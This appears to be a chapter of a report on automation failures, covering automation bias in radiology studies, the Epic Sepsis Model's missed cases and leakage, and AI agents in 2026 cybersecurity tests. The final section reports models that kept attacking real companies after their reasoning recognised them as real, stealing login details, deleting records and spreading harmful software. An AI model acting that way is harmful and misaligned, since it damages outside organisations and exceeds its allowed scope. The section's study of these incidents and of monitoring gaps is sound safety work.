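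Sánchez takes the clearest experimental estimate of the effect from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each image came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, though no AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, twelve were deliberately wrong.

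| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the experiment has no baseline for measuring how much harm wrong suggestions did. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions improving their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals.

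*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience protected people more fully. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, on brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked harmless features, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3 per cent. Experts may have resisted the marks better than BI-RADS categories because a mark points to one spot that they can inspect and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS category is an overall judgement. With only nine readers, the difference could also be due to chance.

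A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, again with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen mammograms on which the AI often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy cases. Readers working alone found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI they found only 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in those cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

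Surprisingly, the readers did better with the AI on the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them compared with 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that suggests why. The AI marked a normal mammogram in three places but gave each a low suspicion score, between 10 and 35 per cent. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked the mammogram as suspicious without the AI, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them. But the readers always used the AI in the second round, and they may instead have become more reluctant to call women back by then. That would also have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases. A study that varied the order could separate the two explanations.

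People's trust in wrong advice may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

These experiments exaggerate how often people receive wrong advice. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, 300 times the rate in the warehouse example. But the experiments don't necessarily exaggerate how often people follow wrong advice, because the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear, while someone who uses a good system every day may have seen thousands.

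*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot from the notes of those who did not. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot or if it had agreed with them, so the result does not show what physicians would do when the chatbot was wrong.

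### Mode confusion

An operator may be alert and sceptical but still be mistaken about what the system is doing, or not know what it will do next. This is called mode confusion. For example, a driver might take her hands off the wheel because she thinks the car is steering, when only its cruise control is on.

Bainbridge reports the conclusion of Enstrom and Rouse (1977) that a person sharing work with a computer must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the same problems arise as in a human team that never agreed who was responsible for what. She also cites evidence that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

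The Tempe operator had no way to know that the car had begun to suppress braking. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) adds that the designers had chosen not to alert her when the vision software struggled to identify a possible threat. She was looking down, so a better display alone would not have helped her, though a sound might have.

Advice that keeps changing can cause a similar problem. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives an invented example in which software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the order changes every few moments, or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the software even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. An experiment would be needed to find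 out which habit is more common.

### No independent way to check

Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The computer considers more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, so the operator can't verify each decision in time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered inadequate.

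An automatic system can hide signs of a fault from the operator. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak and the controller compensates by letting in more liquid. The level on the operator's screen stays normal until the inlet valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge recommends designing automatic systems to fail obviously and to detect unusual corrections like this one. She also supports a proposal to wire the most important displays directly to the plant, so that operators can still read them if the computer fails.

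Paying more attention does not help a supervisor who has no information independent of the automation. Waymo's remote assistant, for example, was in Michigan and depended on what the car sent from Texas. A radio message from the school bus driver that children were boarding would have been an independent check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to corroborate, so automation bias is probably worst where there is no independent check.

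### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations might help people who follow wrong advice because they cannot check it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with its suggestions, and finally with suggestions and heatmaps highlighting the areas the AI had relied on. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw a shifted suggestion before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1 per cent of cases without heatmaps and 17.8 per cent with them.

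That is a large improvement, but only six radiologists took part, and they had already seen the same mammograms twice by the time they got the heatmaps. The experiment also casts doubt on the popular safeguard of making radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's. Without heatmaps, radiologists who did this still abandoned a correct first opinion for a wrong suggestion in 33.9 per cent of the altered cases. A record of the first opinion would at least let a colleague notice the change.

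The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations improved accuracy only slightly. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap of the areas behind the prediction. When the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong nearly a third of the time. A heatmap shows which areas influenced the prediction, but the surgeon still has to judge whether those areas are good evidence for it.

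Warnings also often fail to stop people from trusting automation too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Clinicians cannot tell from a general warning which advice to reject.

Training does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers planted serious mistakes in the model's advice on three of the cases. According to Sánchez, that group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained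 group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

### When people and machines do better together

The largest trials show a benefit from AI help. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. False alarms and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, so radiologists apparently did not overlook more dangerous cancers when they used AI. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

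A rough calculation shows how this can be true even if the readers in the British experiment did rely too much on the AI. Suppose that software marks 90 of 100 cancers. A reader working alone would find about seven of the ten it misses. With the software she finds only four, as in that experiment, so automation bias makes her miss three more cancers. If she accepts all 90 correct marks, she finds 94 in total. That is more than the software finds alone, and more than she would find alone unless she could spot at least 87 of those 90 without help. The AI in the experiment missed 35 per cent of the cancers instead of 10, so the same bias would make readers miss about 11 more in every 100.

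A person and an AI working together can outperform either one alone if each detects things the other misses. The large trials do not quite prove that this happened, because MASAI had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, and colonoscopy software cannot examine anyone without a doctor.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, fifty physicians worked on complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. According to Sánchez, those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on an image at a glance, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The physicians may therefore have been unable to tell when to accept the advice. They may also have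 asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work in which training or closer collaboration with the model may have produced larger gains.

Whether automation helps also depends on workload. Bainbridge reports that in one set of simulator experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another study, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Automation is more likely to help when it removes work than when it adds a second opinion to work the person is still doing.

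In all of these medical trials, the person had time to look again, but operators often do not. Bainbridge argues that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process.

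## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

Medical software can fail for months without an obvious event for investigators to reconstruct, unlike a car that hits someone or drives into flood water. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff about sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Researchers who later went through the records of one large Michigan hospital found that the program had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases there over about ten months.

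### What the model predicted

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages its organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, and early antibiotics and fluids are associated with better survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites studies that link each hour of delay to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. A program that recognised sepsis a few hours before doctors did could therefore save many lives.

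Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, sells the patient-record software that many hospitals use. It released its first sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using records from three health care organisations. The inputs came from the patient's record and included antibiotics.

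The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerted clinicians when the score reached a threshold. Each hospital chose its own threshold. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6. A clinician who received an alert still had to decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

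### Missed cases and false alarms

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a stay as a sepsis case if the patient met federal surveillance criteria, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays.

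The Michigan researchers measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. MedCity News (2021) misread this as the model classifying 63 per cent of patients correctly, which is a different quantity that depends on the threshold.

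At Michigan's threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases and flagged 6,971 stays. For 1,000 hospital stays, that works out as follows, with the figures rounded so that rows and columns add up:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

About one alert in eight was right. A random selection of 181 stays would have included 12 cases of sepsis, ten fewer than the model found. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients it found, and only 183, or about five per 1,000 stays, had not received timely antibiotics. Staff therefore got about 38 alerts for each patient they might have treated sooner because of one.

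According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. Lowering any threshold has this effect, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

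A better explanation for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's is that they measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis defined sepsis by billing codes and placed its onset differently, but was not wrong. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65, similar to Michigan's result. However, results varied so much between hospitals that this average is a poor guide to any one of them.

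### Clinicians' suspicion as an input

Suppose a nurse notices at 2 p.m. that a patient is confused and breathing fast. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria, and a lactate measurement, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. At 2.30 the doctor orders antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, and at 2.45 the model's score rises from 4 to 7 and triggers an alert. At 4 p.m. the test results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis.

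An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal definition will count this as a correct prediction made 75 minutes in advance. But the alert was useless to the doctor, who had already recognised the sepsis and whose own order had raised the score. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the later Michigan study, suspected that Epic's model relied on such data.

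The definition of sepsis that Epic used in development probably made the problem worse. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) describes it as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. If the outcome in the training data partly records what doctors did, then signs that a doctor has started to act will predict it very well. The model resembles the classifier that used snow to recognise bears, although the snow was there by coincidence, while antibiotics are given because a doctor already suspects sepsis.

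Kamran and colleagues tested for leakage by changing which of the model's scores they counted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

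| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

The last row covers the only alerts that clinicians could have learned something new from. Five per cent of these alerts were correct, and 4.9 per cent of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information.

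The decline may have causes other than leakage. The model has less information early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. The scoring method may also have understated the model's performance, because it used the highest score from each stay, and patients treated within hours had little time to reach a high one.

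To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests, roughly, that more than half of the decline came from the harder task and the rest from leakage. The result supports Wiens's suspicion, but it also means that removing antibiotics from the inputs would not by itself have produced a good early warning. All the data came from one medical centre, and leakage could contribute more or less to the score at hospitals where doctors order tests earlier or later.

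### The pandemic and distribution shift

In March 2020, American hospitals cancelled planned operations, people with milder illnesses stayed away, and the wards filled with COVID-19 patients. The mix of patients changed within weeks while the model's weights stayed the same, so this was a case of distribution shift.

Such a shift can take two forms. Let *x* be a patient's inputs, such as temperature and pulse, and *y* the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis. *P(x)* is how common each combination of inputs is, and *P(y|x)* is the probability of sepsis given those inputs. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during the pandemic, calls a change in *P(x)* over time "data drift" and a change in *P(y|x)* "concept drift".

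A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and its software sends an alert for everyone with a fever. Then a new virus arrives that causes fever but not bacterial sepsis.

| | Patients with a fever | Those with bacterial sepsis | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30 | 30 per cent |
| Only *P(x)* changes | 300 | 90 | 30 per cent |
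| Only *P(y\|x)* changes | 100 | 10 | 10 per cent |
| Both change | 300 | 30 | 10 per cent |

In the second row, fever is more common, but a patient with fever is as likely to have sepsis as before. Each alert is therefore as reliable as it was, and the hospital mainly needs more staff to respond. In the third row, the number of correct alerts has fallen by two-thirds and the hospital needs a new model, but nobody has an obvious reason to investigate because the total number of alerts is unchanged. A change in *P(x)* can also reduce accuracy if patients for whom the model was always poor become more common.

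Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems during the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634.

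The absence of healthier patients explains part of this. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to about 14 per cent. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data the model used. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their figures establish a change in *P(x)* but not in *P(y|x)*. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the problem to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever, but the alert counts alone cannot confirm it.

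Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses had complained that there were too many. Such complaints can reveal a problem with the model only when it causes too many alerts. If the pandemic had instead made the model send fewer alerts and miss more cases, the nurses would have had no reason to complain.

Slower changes are even harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, built on intensive-care data from 2008 to 2010. On patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed about one more case per 100 patients and raised seven more false alarms. Nobody on a ward relying on memory would notice a decline of that size spread over seven years or more.

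Shift also occurs when a hospital installs a model built on other hospitals' patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals, the model did worse at those with higher rates of sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses, which are the hospitals that need it most.

Hospitals can check for a change in *P(x)* automatically because they have the inputs straight away. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes monitoring that detected the effects of COVID-19 and of changes in the number of certain laboratory tests. Hospitals can see a change in *P(y|x)* only after someone has established which patients had sepsis, and doctors and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

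### Why the harm was hard to see

The software might fail to send an alert at midnight for a patient with pneumonia who is getting worse. If a doctor diagnoses sepsis in the morning and starts treatment but the patient dies, the record will contain the diagnosis, the drugs and the times, but not the missed alert. It will look like the record of any other death from sepsis, because some patients die even with good care.

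Most of the progression from error to accident is still present. The developers made an error when they used treatment both as an input and as part of the outcome, and this put a fault in the formula. Each missing alert was a failure. The hazard was a patient whose sepsis neither the software nor the staff had detected. No specific accident can be identified, however, because any harm would appear only as a slightly higher death rate among thousands of patients, and an investigator could not say which of them would otherwise have lived.

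Nobody was required to look for the sepsis cases the model missed. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices. There was also no central place to report a patient who received poor care because of faulty AI. To count the missed cases, the Michigan researchers had to choose a definition of sepsis, apply it to every hospital stay and compare the timing of sepsis with the model's scores.

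Even such a count can leave out the worst cases, because many definitions of sepsis require that doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If neither the doctors nor the software recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient does not meet these definitions, and a study using one records the case as a correct "no alert".

The size of the harm is unknown. The model missed 1,709 cases, but fewer patients than that went untreated, because doctors recognised many of the cases on their own. A missed case would do harm if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance, a form of the excessive trust seen in the radiology experiments. False alarms could do harm by distracting staff, teaching them to ignore alerts, or leading to needless antibiotics. None of the Michigan studies measured how often any of this happened.

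Epic told reporters that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the model was associated with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In 2024 it told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had published good results with other workflows. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study in which patients did not get antibiotics any sooner when the model was used.

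These findings can be compatible. A hospital that installs a sepsis alert often also trains its staff and sets rules for responding, and those measures may help even if the alerts are poor. An association between the alerts and fewer deaths therefore doesn't show how much the alerts themselves contributed. A trial that randomly assigned similar patients to care with or without the alerts could measure that contribution.

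Epic's developers knew that antibiotics were an input to the model. The company told Fierce Healthcare, for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that its customer website gave accuracy figures and details of the model's training. But those figures used Epic's own definition of sepsis, and a hospital that relied on them would not have learned how few cases the model caught before its doctors did. Any hospital could have found this out from its own records, as Michigan did. The model's accuracy was a known unknown for hospitals that knew they had not checked it. Many others probably assumed that Epic's figures had settled the question, and for them it was an unknown unknown.

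### The second version

Epic released a revised model in November 2022. It replaces the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past patients, which should reduce the shift between the developer's data and theirs. It defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international clinical standard, instead of by billing codes. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, so leakage remains possible.

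Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated this version on 227,091 visits to four health systems between 2023 and 2025, while the first version ran silently in the background. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of recognising sepsis. These results are good evidence that the revision dealt with most of the leakage.

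At Michigan, the new model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at a threshold that raised false alarms for about 17 per cent of patients without sepsis. The old model had the same rate of false alarms in the 2021 study but caught only 33 per cent of cases, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent.

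Another weakness of the evaluation is that the new model was sending real alerts, which could make its predictions come true. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

The choice of Sepsis-3 also affects which warnings count as early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the new model's typical warning came 1.9 hours before that point. The clinicians may have suspected sepsis sooner on paper than they would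 on a busy ward, but a warning that comes before the patient meets the definition can still come later than the patient needs it.

Alerts remain a burden. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many studies score each patient once, usually by their highest prediction, although staff receive predictions throughout the stay. When each prediction was evaluated separately, the new model needed 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would develop within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but this does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

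The threshold for catching 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. All four health systems in their study had made the local adjustment, so none of the results apply to hospitals that skip it. Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

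## AI agents that reached real organisations during tests, 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, reviewed its test records and found that Claude had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations. Nobody at Anthropic had known about the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

Claude was working as an *AI agent*, a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses the next command, often for hundreds of steps without a person approving each one. Before releasing an agent, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards the released version needs. In most of these tests, the machines are supposed to be cut off from the internet so that a successful attack harms nobody.

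### An open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside testing firm, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block cyberattacks in released versions.

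The machines had a live internet connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about the connection. The misunderstanding was the error, and the open connection was the fault. In two of the three incidents, the triggering condition was that the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target and searched more widely.

The test records include each model's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. They show that the three models responded differently to signs that they had reached real systems:

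| Model | What it reached | Harm | After signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company whose web address matched the fictional company's name | Took login details and user data, and deleted records | Its reasoning identified the company as real, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | 15 systems that installed harmful software it had published, then a security company's database | Took the security company's login details and used them | Its reasoning explained the signs away, and it continued |
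| An internal research model, in one run | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Gained unauthorised access | Its reasoning concluded that the target was real, and it stopped |

The July disclosure did not mention the deleted records, which appear in a longer assessment that Anthropic published later in the year. The assessment also added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it could not abort its task. Anthropic missed this incident in July because it had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

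The January intrusion therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other intrusions for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and identified all three incidents by the second. The open connection had been an unknown unknown for both companies, even though their logs contained the evidence.

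A random check would probably have missed that evidence. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July involved an intrusion, and before then it had generally checked only a sample of its test records. If it had checked one run in a hundred at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 6 per cent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that logs of simulated attacks are full of suspicious activity, so ordinary monitoring software also flags actions the agent is allowed to take. The real intrusions usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Checking before each test whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much easier than searching the logs afterwards.

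### One supplier, several companies

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into an outside company during a test. The test was another capture-the-flag exercise. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this.

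Google's case became public in September. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026) dates it to May and reports that Irregular ran that test too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI as an affected customer, though Irregular's own account does not name any of those affected.

Irregular traces its customers' cases to one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They usually check that such names are not in use, but missed a little-known website with a matching address. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the agent attacked the real site.

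This explains what Opus 4.7 did, and it fits the domain mix-up in Google's test. It does not explain Anthropic's other two July incidents, which happened in different scenarios and did not depend on the matching name. The open connection is a better candidate for a shared cause, because all four of Anthropic's incidents required one and Meta describes the same fault.

Irregular tests models for many of the leading AI companies, so several incidents might have occurred in its tests even if its environments were no worse than others. Anthropic's second search is stronger evidence that they were worse. It covered about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents of similar severity. All four incidents had occurred in environments built by Irregular. Other environments also had faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment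 and security efforts* (2026) reports that models had used various misconfigurations in the company's internal tests, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers often protect a system with several safeguards, so that if one fails, another still works. This is much less effective against *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause disables them all.

Suppose the warehouse robot has several separate devices for stopping it, and each fails once in 100 times it is needed. In the middle column below, the devices fail independently. In the right-hand column, a tenth of each device's failures come from a shared power supply.

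| Number of devices | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| 2 | 1 time in 10,000 | about 1 time in 925 |
| 3 | 1 time in 1,000,000 | about 1 time in 1,000 |

With the shared supply, two devices fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third device hardly helps, because the supply still disables all three once in every 1,000 times.

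Because Anthropic's staff believed that the test environment was sealed, they could leave out the filters and see little need to watch the runs as they happened. They also told the agent that it had no internet access, which made its safety training less likely to stop it from attacking a real company. A single false belief therefore weakened several safeguards at once, unlike the accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow explained by interactions between separate failures. In its August post, Anthropic accepts that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

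Anthropic, Meta and Google used the same supplier, which exposed them to the same fault. Their tests were therefore not independent, even though the companies have separate staff and models. Similarly, Waymo's cars all misread the same closed lane because they run the same software.

### Misconfiguration or behaviour

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests rather than in how the models behaved. There is good evidence for this view. The models had been told to attack something and told that nothing around them was real. According to Anthropic, they pursued no goal except the flag and never tried to hide what they had done. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

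But this view relied heavily on the models' reasoning, in which they kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. In its second assessment, Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models: biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

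Most of the support for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of computer output from the run, one at a time and out of context. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

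The researchers also repeatedly replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the harmful software, adding signs that the target was real. The model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent without the added signs. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, as before. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the model was simply misled. If it had attacked only because its instructions described a simulation, signs of a real target should have made attacks less common.

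When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

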